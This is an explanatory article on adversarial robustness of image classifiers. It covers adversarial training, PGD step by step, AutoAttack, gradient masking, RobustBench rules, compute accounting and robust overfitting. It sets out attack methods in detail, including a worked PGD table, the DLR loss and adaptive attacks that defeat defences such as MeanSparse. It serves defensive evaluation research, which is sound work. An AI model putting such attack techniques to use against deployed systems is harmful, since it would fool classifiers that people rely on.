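# Adversarial robustness on a budget: larger networks, more data and fine-tuning compared

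## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to answer correctly on such inputs. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. The standard way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples made against the network itself as it learns.

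The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) added a faint pattern to the photograph, changing the pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. It labelled the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

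Their explanation for why small changes to an image can have a large effect is that the changes add up. A linear model computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker can increase each value by a small amount $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and decrease it by $\epsilon$ where its weight is negative. This raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect can be large because $n$ is large. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 shifts the sum by about $96m$. Deep networks consist largely of near-linear pieces, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this makes them vulnerable in the same way.

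Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change mostly cancels out, so training on noisy pictures is a poor defence. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, while two networks trained on noisy pictures misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

### Threat models and the two accuracies

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states what changes the attacker may make, how large they may be, and what the attacker knows. The most common threat model in this field lets the attacker change every pixel but caps the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any one value. The cap is called the perturbation radius, written $\epsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets each one move by up to 8 steps. *Auto-ART* (2026), which includes a survey of the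 field, traces the use of this radius as a standard for small images to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Some cap is necessary because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half the full range can turn any picture a uniform grey, which would defeat any classifier.

Measured robustness also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients from them, while a black-box attacker does not have the weights. Mądry and colleagues used the same seven-step method to attack one of their adversarially trained networks with different levels of knowledge. The network classified 50.0% of the test images correctly when the attack used its own weights, 64.2% when the attack used an independently trained copy's weights, and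 86.0% when it used those of a copy with ordinary training. Reporting only the last figure would overstate white-box robustness by 36 percentage points.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the model to misclassify. The network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. The attack therefore lowered accuracy by 41.5 percentage points, which is a success rate of about 48% (41.5/87.3).

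Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the same bookkeeping as an identity:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is the sum of the natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ and the boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$. The natural error is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without any perturbation, and the boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within the radius of a point where its answer changes. For the network above, the robust error is 12.7% + 41.5% = 54.2%.

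Robust error counts every input for which some allowed change causes a mistake. An attack searches for such a change but can miss it, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. The same network scored 56.1% against a single-step attack, ten points higher than against a twenty-step attack. Papers on image classifiers therefore usually report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

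### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of labelled images, the smaller of which is CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, divided evenly among ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. The dataset is small enough for researchers to train dozens of networks on it and compare them.

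ImageNet is much closer to a practical task. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) drew the benchmark from a larger collection of about 14 million images, as they describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The benchmark's photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and people labelled each one with a category from a list of 1,000. According to ImageNet's site, the commonly used version has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. In this field "ImageNet" nearly always means this subset, and the usual radius is 4/255, half that of CIFAR-10.

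Neither CIFAR-10 nor ImageNet is close to solved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. The 30 ImageNet models average 73.1% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy, against 91.0% clean for the best ordinary model. Part of the gap in clean accuracy arises because robust models tend to use older or weaker architectures. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust models averaged 7.6 points lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. These differences are probably a fairer estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces clean accuracy, though the match is only approximate for many of the CIFAR-10 models.

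### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its average loss on the training pictures small. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried mixing in adversarial examples, giving clean and altered pictures equal weight and remaking the altered ones as the network changed. On MNIST this cut the error rate under their own one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then wrote down the objective that most later work uses. For a training set of $N$ pictures it comes to this:

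$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network, the only thing that training can change.
- $x_i$ is the $i$-th training picture and $y_i$ its correct label. Adding up over all $N$ pictures and dividing by $N$ gives an average, which stands in for the average over every picture the network might meet.
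- $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of that picture, one number for every pixel value, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the threat model allows. At a radius of 8/255, $\mathcal{S}$ holds every perturbation with no entry larger than 8/255 in either direction.
- $L$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

The inner maximisation in the formula is the attack, which finds the allowed change to a picture that most increases the loss under the current weights. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses weights that keep the average loss low even under these worst changes. In code, each training step attacks every picture in a batch using the current weights, then performs an ordinary weight update on the attacked pictures with their original labels. Because the update changes the weights, the next step needs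 a fresh attack. These repeated attacks are the main source of extra computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times the computation of an ordinary one.

It isn't obvious that this loop solves the problem as written, because the weight update treats the attacked picture as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst-case point is still a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. But neural networks with the usual components are not smooth in the required sense, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and rely on experiments, in which the loss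 on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The usual method for the inner maximisation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from minimisation. Here the method descends on the negative of the loss, which means that it climbs the loss.) For a single picture $x$ with label $y$, each step updates the perturbation $\delta$ by the rule

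$$\delta^{t} = \operatorname{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\!\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{t-1},\, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\nabla_{\delta} L$ is the gradient, which records for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and how strongly. PGD keeps only the sign, so each value moves by exactly $\alpha$ in the harmful direction (or stays put if its gradient is zero). The projection $\operatorname{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}$ then pulls back any value that has gone outside the radius.

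This example uses three pixel values, 100, 150 and 200, with a radius of 8 and a step size of 2, all in units of 1/255. The radius and step size are common settings for CIFAR-10. The gradient signs below are invented; a real attack computes them with a backward pass through the network at every step.

| Stage | Gradient signs | Perturbation after the step | After projection | Pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
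| Random start | – | – | +5, −3, +7 | 105, 147, 207 |
| Step 1 | +, −, + | +7, −5, +9 | +7, −5, +8 | 107, 145, 208 |
| Step 2 | +, −, − | +9, −7, +6 | +8, −7, +6 | 108, 143, 206 |
| Step 3 | +, −, − | +10, −9, +4 | +8, −8, +4 | 108, 142, 204 |

The attack begins at a random point inside the allowed range, so each picture starts from a different place each time it appears in training. In step 1 the third value would be 9 away from its original, so the projection cuts the difference back to 8. In step 2 the gradient for that value changes sign, so the attack moves it in the opposite direction. A single large step could not have made that correction, because it uses the gradient at only one point. The first two values end at the edge of the range and the third ends inside it. PGD-10 is this procedure with ten steps.

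PGD can still miss the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The restarts ended on different peaks but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that a network which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients. Some later papers treat the conjecture as settled. For example, *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong, 2020) describes the result of PGD training as "certified robustness", which is too strong because a certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation can fool the network. Mądry and colleagues have good evidence, but not proof, that better perturbations are hard to find.

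### Weighing clean against robust accuracy

TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training from Zhang and colleagues, minimizes the ordinary loss on the clean picture plus a weighted penalty for how much the network's output differs between the clean picture and its adversarial version. Raising the penalty's weight generally increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small network. At a weight of 0.1, the network had 91.3% clean accuracy and 26.5% robust accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack. A weight of 1 gave 87.0% and 44.7%, and a weight of 5 gave 81.7% and 50.6%. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 therefore added about 18 points of robust accuracy and lost about 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 added about 6 and lost more than 5.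 Anyone comparing two robust models needs both accuracies for each, since changing this weight alone can make either model look better.

In some problems, accuracy on clean inputs necessarily conflicts with robustness. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that learns every stripe makes no errors on clean inputs, but every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker can always flip the answer. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. Real photographs are far less extreme, and it's unclear how much of the observed trade-off is unavoidable. TRADES also needs to be tested with strong attacks because, according to *Auto-ART*, later work found that it produces gradient masking under some settings. Gradient masking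 means that the gradients stop being useful to an attacker but the adversarial examples remain.

### Starting from random weights or from a trained model

The formulas above apply whatever the initial weights are. Training from scratch starts from random weights, so the network learns to recognise objects and resist attacks at the same time, and the inner attack has to be computed throughout. Adversarial fine-tuning starts from the weights of an already trained model, often one trained in the ordinary way, and adds a short period of adversarial training. Jeddi and colleagues proposed fine-tuning as a replacement for the full procedure, and report that it reduced computation by a factor of 8 to 10 while improving both clean and robust accuracy.

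There is also evidence on the other ways to use a compute budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* already linked robustness to larger networks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success rates fall by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, so each further point requires adding more parameters than the last (the attacks there were mostly corruptions and masks, which are milder than PGD). Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million generated CIFAR-10 images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Longer training is the most doubtful option, because in an experiment by Jeddi and colleagues, robustness on test images peaked early and then declined as training went on. Someone with a fixed budget has to decide whether to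 use it on a larger network, more data, longer training, or a short fine-tuning of an existing model.

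## Measuring robustness and counting its cost

Choosing among these options means comparing published results, but researchers test robustness in different ways and count different things as cost. Robust accuracies are comparable only if they were measured with the same attacks, radii and test images, and costs are comparable only if they cover the same work.

### What AutoAttack runs

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack because most researchers were testing defences only with PGD or something weaker, and PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

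1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the radius. At set checkpoints it halves the step if the loss has stopped improving, and resumes from the best point so far. It takes 100 steps.
2. APGD with the DLR loss (explained below) aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes that the network scores highest.
3. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, where PGD searches for the highest loss within the radius.
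4. Square Attack is a black-box attack. It tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Users have no settings to tune, so they cannot weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

PGD-20 normally uses a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Both choices can weaken the attack, but the loss seems to matter more. Across 43 networks, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy, and 54.0% under APGD with the same loss. Changing APGD's loss to DLR lowered the average to 48.5%.

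Cross-entropy fails when a network is extremely confident. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 10, 7 and 4, and the first class is correct. Its probability is then about 95%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but the other two probabilities fall below $e^{-299}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient is a sum of terms weighted by those probabilities and by the correct class's distance from 100%, so it becomes zero as well, and PGD has no direction to follow. The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio, "logits" being the scores) avoids the problem by dividing one difference in scores by another:

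$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{rival}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the score of the correct class, $s_{\text{rival}}$ is the best score among the wrong classes, and $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{third}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5, before and after the multiplication. (The version aimed at particular wrong classes has a slightly different denominator.)

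The error from a weak attack varies so much between networks that a reader can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with adversarial interpolation training kept 71.4% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, while the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.8%. Under all of AutoAttack, the order reversed, with the first keeping 36.5% and the second 44.0%. Croce and Hein retested 49 networks whose developers had published a robust accuracy. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the published one for all but one network, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for 8.

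A model can still appear robust under one attack and fail under another. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) tested several ways of fine-tuning CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text. One of them, TGA-ZSR, averaged 15.8% robust accuracy over 16 datasets under PGD-10, but only 0.2% under an attack using the CW loss, which compares the correct class's score directly with the highest wrong one.

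PGD is still useful during development. Bartoldson and colleagues report that, for their kind of network, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with the CW loss is only about 1 point higher than under AutoAttack, and PGD takes much less compute. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, used PGD-20 to choose their training settings and AutoAttack to compare the finished networks with other people's. That seems sensible, since a small constant error has little effect on comparisons between variants of one recipe.

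### Gradient masking and black-box tests

The vanishing gradient in the example above is one form of gradient masking. It happened in practice to a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues, which had 81.3% clean accuracy and still had 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy. Under AutoAttack it had 40.2%. Simply dividing the network's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective against it. (Its developers weren't misled: they had reported 43.2%.)

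The k-winners-take-all defence, which keeps only the largest activations in each network layer, is a worse case. Its developers, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. FAB, which relies on gradients, found no adversarial examples, and the two APGD attacks left accuracy at 40.0% and 32.3%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left it at 20.4%. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%.

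A white-box attacker has more information than a black-box attacker, so a black-box attack should not normally do better. When it does, the gradients are probably misleading. Another black-box test is the transfer attack, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples against their own model and tries them on the target. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) explains that this can get around gradient masking because adversarial examples often transfer between models.

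However, black-box tests are a poor substitute for white-box ones and are mainly useful for checking their results. Square Attack alone left the network of Mądry and colleagues with 53.1% accuracy, nine points above the AutoAttack figure.

### RobustBench's rules

The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from it, because these tend to make standard attacks fail without being much more robust:

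- classifiers whose gradients with respect to the input are zero, for example because they round the input coarsely
- classifiers with a random component, which may give different answers to the same picture
- classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every input, which makes gradients very expensive to compute

A new leaderboard entry needs a public paper and the trained weights, and the maintainers then run the test themselves. The $\ell_\infty$ radii are the usual ones for each dataset, and every ImageNet entry is tested on the same 5,000 validation images. The leaderboard marks entries that used extra training data and shows a warning if Square Attack brings robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the white-box result.

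These rules catch a lot, but AutoAttack is a fixed test, and a new defence may happen to resist it. The leaderboard therefore has a second column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, including with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. The CIFAR-10 record holder differs between the two columns. MeanSparse, a component that can be added to a trained network, has the highest AutoAttack figure on RobustBench, at 75.28%. Its developers added it to Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which has 73.71% without it. An attack that replaces the component's gradient with a smoother approximation lowers the MeanSparse figure to 73.10%, so the apparent gain of 1.6 points becomes a small loss.

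The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. RobustBench lists MeanSparse there at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, compared with 42.66% for the network without it, and neither entry has the warning.

### Radius, sample size and precision

ImageNet results at 2/255 and 4/255 cannot be compared. The larger radius allows every change that the smaller one does, so a network's true robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most its accuracy at 2/255, and usually lower. The size of the drop depends on the network. Croce and Hein tested two closely related CIFAR-10 classifiers at 4/255 and 8/255. JEM-10's robust accuracy fell from 48.0% to 9.9%, a factor of 4.8, and JEM-0's fell from 42.6% to 6.4%, a factor of 6.7. Adversarially trained networks probably fall less steeply, but there is no general conversion factor. A network with 60% at 2/255 may be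 more or less robust than one with 50% at 4/255, and the only way to find out is to test both at the same radius.

A fair comparison also requires the same norm. The largest network of Wang and colleagues has 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet for an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255, but 46.7% for an $\ell_1$ radius of 75, which limits the sum of all the changes. A robust accuracy of 100% is not always the right target, because at 8/255 some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fit their labels.

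Testing on a small sample of images makes the measured robust accuracy less precise. AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one V100 graphics processor (GPU) for a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, so researchers often test on fewer images. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. It falls to about 1.4 points with 5,000 images and about 1 point with 10,000. AutoAttack's own randomness is negligible by comparison. Croce and colleagues repeated the test with four random seeds and found standard deviations below 0.02 points.

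Waseda and colleagues found that attacks computed with 32-bit numbers are significantly stronger than the same attacks with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because 16-bit arithmetic rounds more of the small gradients to zero. They therefore used 32 bits for every method they compared. Their AutoAttack figures come from 1,000 images per dataset and only the cross-entropy and DLR losses, so they aren't equivalent to RobustBench's. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) note that public software libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, some with bugs that weaken them.

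### Units of cost

The most portable unit of training cost is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. (Confusingly, "FLOPS" can also mean operations per second, which is a speed.) Bartoldson and colleagues count in forward passes, one forward pass being the work of computing the network's output for a batch of pictures. An ordinary training step costs about 3: one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass that finds the gradients of the weights. Their adversarial step, with PGD-10 and the TRADES loss, costs 27:

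| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass to the picture only | 20 |
| Output on the clean pictures, which the attack needs | 1 |
| Outputs on the clean and attacked pictures, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass to the weights, over both sets of pictures | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

This explains the factor of nine in the previous section. By the same accounting, adversarial training with $K$ attack steps and the plain cross-entropy loss takes $(2K+3)/3$ times as much compute as ordinary training, or about 1.7 times for one step, 3 for three steps and 7.7 for ten. Wang and colleagues count differently, treating three-step training as 2.0 times the compute of one-step training, where this formula gives 1.8. FLOP totals from two papers may therefore not match exactly even for identical work.

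GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran. They are closer to what a user pays, and they include time lost to slow data loading or communication between GPUs. But they depend on the hardware, since a V100 does less work in an hour than the newer A100.

Inference compute is the computation needed to classify each new picture. For a model in heavy use, the total can exceed the computation used in training, and it's easy to overlook robustness gains that come from using more of it. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a ConvNeXt-L network trained on pictures 224 pixels wide has 57.7% robust accuracy when tested at that size and 59.4% when tested at 320 pixels. The larger pictures have about twice as many pixels, so each prediction takes roughly twice as much computation. Some RobustBench entries also combine two networks, and the user has to run both.

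### Marginal and total cost

The marginal compute of a robust model is the extra computation needed to produce it from what already exists. The total compute also includes training the starting model, generating any synthetic data, and running the trials used to find good settings. The two differ widely for the method of Waseda and colleagues, which fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet pictures with detailed captions that another model writes beforehand. Fine-tuning the smaller CLIP network took about 10 hours on one A100, but writing the captions took about 10 days on two A100s.

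| What the user already has | Work left to do | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and the captions | Fine-tuning | 10 |
| CLIP only | Captions from a small model (3 billion parameters), then fine-tuning | 82 |
| CLIP only | Captions from the model used in the main experiments (8 billion parameters), then fine-tuning | 490 |

The small captioning model gave almost the same average robust accuracy as the large one, 25.5% against 25.8%. None of the three figures includes training CLIP itself.

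Published comparisons often leave out the computation used to train the starting model. Wang and colleagues list one ConvNeXt-L network at $1.8\times10^{19}$ operations and another at $5.3\times10^{19}$, with robust accuracies of 57.7% and 58.5%. The first began from pretrained weights, and they note that their count excludes the pretraining. The eight- to tenfold saving that Jeddi and colleagues report for fine-tuning may also not account for training the starting network.

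Finding good settings can take even more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used over $10^{21}$ operations to train their best network, but over $10^{22}$ on the 238 training runs behind their study. The figure for the best network covers only the training loop, not the generation of its 300 million pictures. Someone who copies their settings and downloads their network doesn't have to repeat any of this computation.

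Marginal cost is the right measure for someone who can download a suitable starting model and needs to make only one model. Total cost is fairer for judging whether one method is inherently cheaper than another, provided the cost of anything reusable is divided among its uses. If a starting model is used for twenty tasks, for example, a twentieth of its cost counts towards each task.

### A checklist for any paper

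1. Are the dataset, norm and radius the same as in the result you are comparing it with?
2. Did the researchers run all four parts of AutoAttack? If they ran only PGD, the true robust accuracy may be far lower.
3. Does any black-box attack beat the white-box ones, or does accuracy stay high at very large radii? Either suggests gradient masking.
4. If the defence adds an unusual component, has anyone attacked that component specifically?
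5. How many test images did they use, at what numerical precision, and what is the clean accuracy?
6. Does the stated cost include the starting model, generated data and trial runs, and which of these can you get for free?
7. How much computation does each prediction need, given the network's size, the picture size and the number of networks?

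## Multi-step adversarial training from scratch: cost and gradual overfitting

Training from random weights with a multi-step attack is the standard that methods using less computation have to match. Each training step takes several times as much computation as in ordinary training, and if training goes on too long, the network loses much of the robustness it had gained.

### The cost of one training step

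With $K$ attack steps and the plain cross-entropy loss, adversarial training takes $(2K+3)/3$ times as much compute as ordinary training, because each attack step takes as much compute as 2 forward passes and each weight update takes as much as 3. In the backward pass, a weight update needs two multiplications of about the same size at each layer, one to carry the gradient back towards the image and one to compute the gradient for the layer's weights. An attack step changes only the image, so it can skip the second multiplication.

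For ten attack steps the ratio is about 7.7. It's tempting to count each attack step as a full training step, which gives $K+1 = 11$, but that includes ten sets of weight gradients that nobody uses. (A program that requests every gradient at each attack step will compute them anyway, and really will need 11 times the computation.)

Bartoldson and colleagues report a higher factor, nine, because they use the TRADES loss, which adds the equivalent of four forward passes and makes the ratio $(2K+7)/3$. They note that reusing the first clean output would save a pass, which would lower the ratio to about 8.7.

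Measured times roughly agree with the formula. On CIFAR-10, Jeddi and colleagues list 5,418 minutes for PGD training and 780 for ordinary training, a ratio of 6.9. On CIFAR-100, the times are 5,157 and 817 minutes, a ratio of 6.3. They don't give the number of attack steps, but both ratios lie between the formula's values for seven steps (5.7) and ten (7.7). Both are also below the ratio of 8 to 10 that they describe as usual for PGD training.

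In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a network of 36 million parameters on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step attack. The run made 78,000 weight updates and took about an hour and a half on 32 Google TPU v3 cores, or 48 core-hours. They chose ten steps because more brought no significant improvement, while using fewer than seven often leads to gradient masking without special care. Seven steps would need 26% less computation than ten.

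Another way to reduce computation is to stop the attack on an image soon after it succeeds. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this on a ResNet-18 in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to about 86%. Accuracy fell by less than a point under PGD-10, but by about 2 points under AutoAttack, from 48.5% to between 46.0% and 46.6%.

### Robustness peaks and then declines

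In ordinary training, it usually does no harm to continue until the network fits its training set perfectly. Adversarial training is different. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training set. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy on test pictures reached 56.8%. By the end it had fallen to 48.6%, although robust accuracy on the training pictures kept rising. They called this decline robust overfitting, and found it on every dataset they tried:

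| Dataset and radius | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final | Clean accuracy at the best point | Clean accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The ImageNet row is the least reliable. It comes from continuing to train a published network, and its final robust accuracy varied by about 9 points between epochs. On the other three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so someone who tracked only clean accuracy would have missed the drop in robustness.

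Rice and colleagues tried several smoother learning rate schedules, and all of them still led to overfitting, with lower peak robust accuracy, so sharp cuts to the learning rate alone don't explain the decline. A larger network doesn't prevent it either. Doubling the network's width raised the best robust accuracy to 58.2% and the final robust accuracy to 51.2%, still a loss of 7 points.

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) found that overfitting on CIFAR-10 was mild at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and grew more severe as the radius increased to 8/255.

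### Two explanations

One explanation is that some training images are too hard for the network to classify robustly, so it memorises them. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using six methods. At their most robust points in training, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. For a much larger network the number was 1,559, so the difficulty depends on the network as well as the image.

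They also proved, for a simplified two-layer network, how such pictures could cause overfitting. The network first learns the features it can represent, and the easy pictures then stop contributing much to the gradient. The hard ones still have a high loss, which the network can reduce only by memorising their random noise. An attacker can then use the memorised noise patterns against new pictures. The proof makes the extreme assumption that the network can't represent the hard pictures' useful features at all, but an experiment on real pictures supports its explanation. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the easy CIFAR-10 pictures with hard ones, overfitting got worse as the share grew.

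Wei and colleagues instead emphasise features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help rule out the eight other classes, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, which the training loss penalises. Late in training the network therefore relies less on shared features, even though they help it resist attacks. The evidence is mostly a correlation, as networks used more shared features at their most robust point than at the end of training. Both explanations could be true, and both suggest that labels which put all the probability on one class are part of the problem.

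*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) is more critical of the training objective itself and describes most earlier remedies as heuristics. In the usual objective, the attack maximises the same loss that training minimises. The paper replaces this with an objective that gives the attack a separate goal, based on the margin between the correct class's score and a wrong one's. In its experiments, this eliminated robust overfitting. However, when Gowal and colleagues simply swapped a margin loss into the standard training attack, their network had 54.7% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack but 48.8% under stronger attacks, where the network trained with the usual loss did 2 points better.

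### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to save the weights regularly and keep the most robust version. Choosing it by test accuracy would make the reported result too optimistic, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 images held out from the training set. For a ResNet-18, the chosen version had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best version from the run. Attacking 1,000 images with PGD-10 after each epoch adds less than 2% to the training computation.

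Early stopping can also save computation, but how much depends on when robustness peaks. In an experiment by Wei and colleagues, it peaked at epoch 108 of 200, so stopping there would have saved 46% of the run. In the runs of Gowal and colleagues, it peaked after about 75 of 90 minutes, so stopping would have saved only a sixth. Early stopping can also sacrifice some clean accuracy, because the most robust version often isn't the most accurate one on clean data, according to *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023). In the table above, this loss is only half a point on CIFAR-10.

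Many apparent improvements on plain PGD training turned out to be no better than stopping it early. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% robust accuracy with early stopping, against the 56.6% reported for TRADES under the same kind of attack. Gowal and colleagues used early stopping for both methods and stronger attacks, and found TRADES ahead, with 51.9% against 50.8% for plain training. A one-point advantage for TRADES is plausible, but small compared with the 8 points that early stopping recovers.

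### Weight averaging and data augmentation

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, and moves it slightly towards the current weights $\theta$ after every update:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The finished model uses the averaged weights $\theta'$. Averaging needs almost no extra computation, and Gowal and colleagues found that it added 1.4 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

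Averaging alone doesn't prevent overfitting. With $\tau = 0.999$, the average mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates, which is about ten epochs at a batch size of 512. Once the network has been overfitting for longer than that, the average overfits too. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the benefit of averaging can depend strongly on $\tau$ and on when averaging begins.

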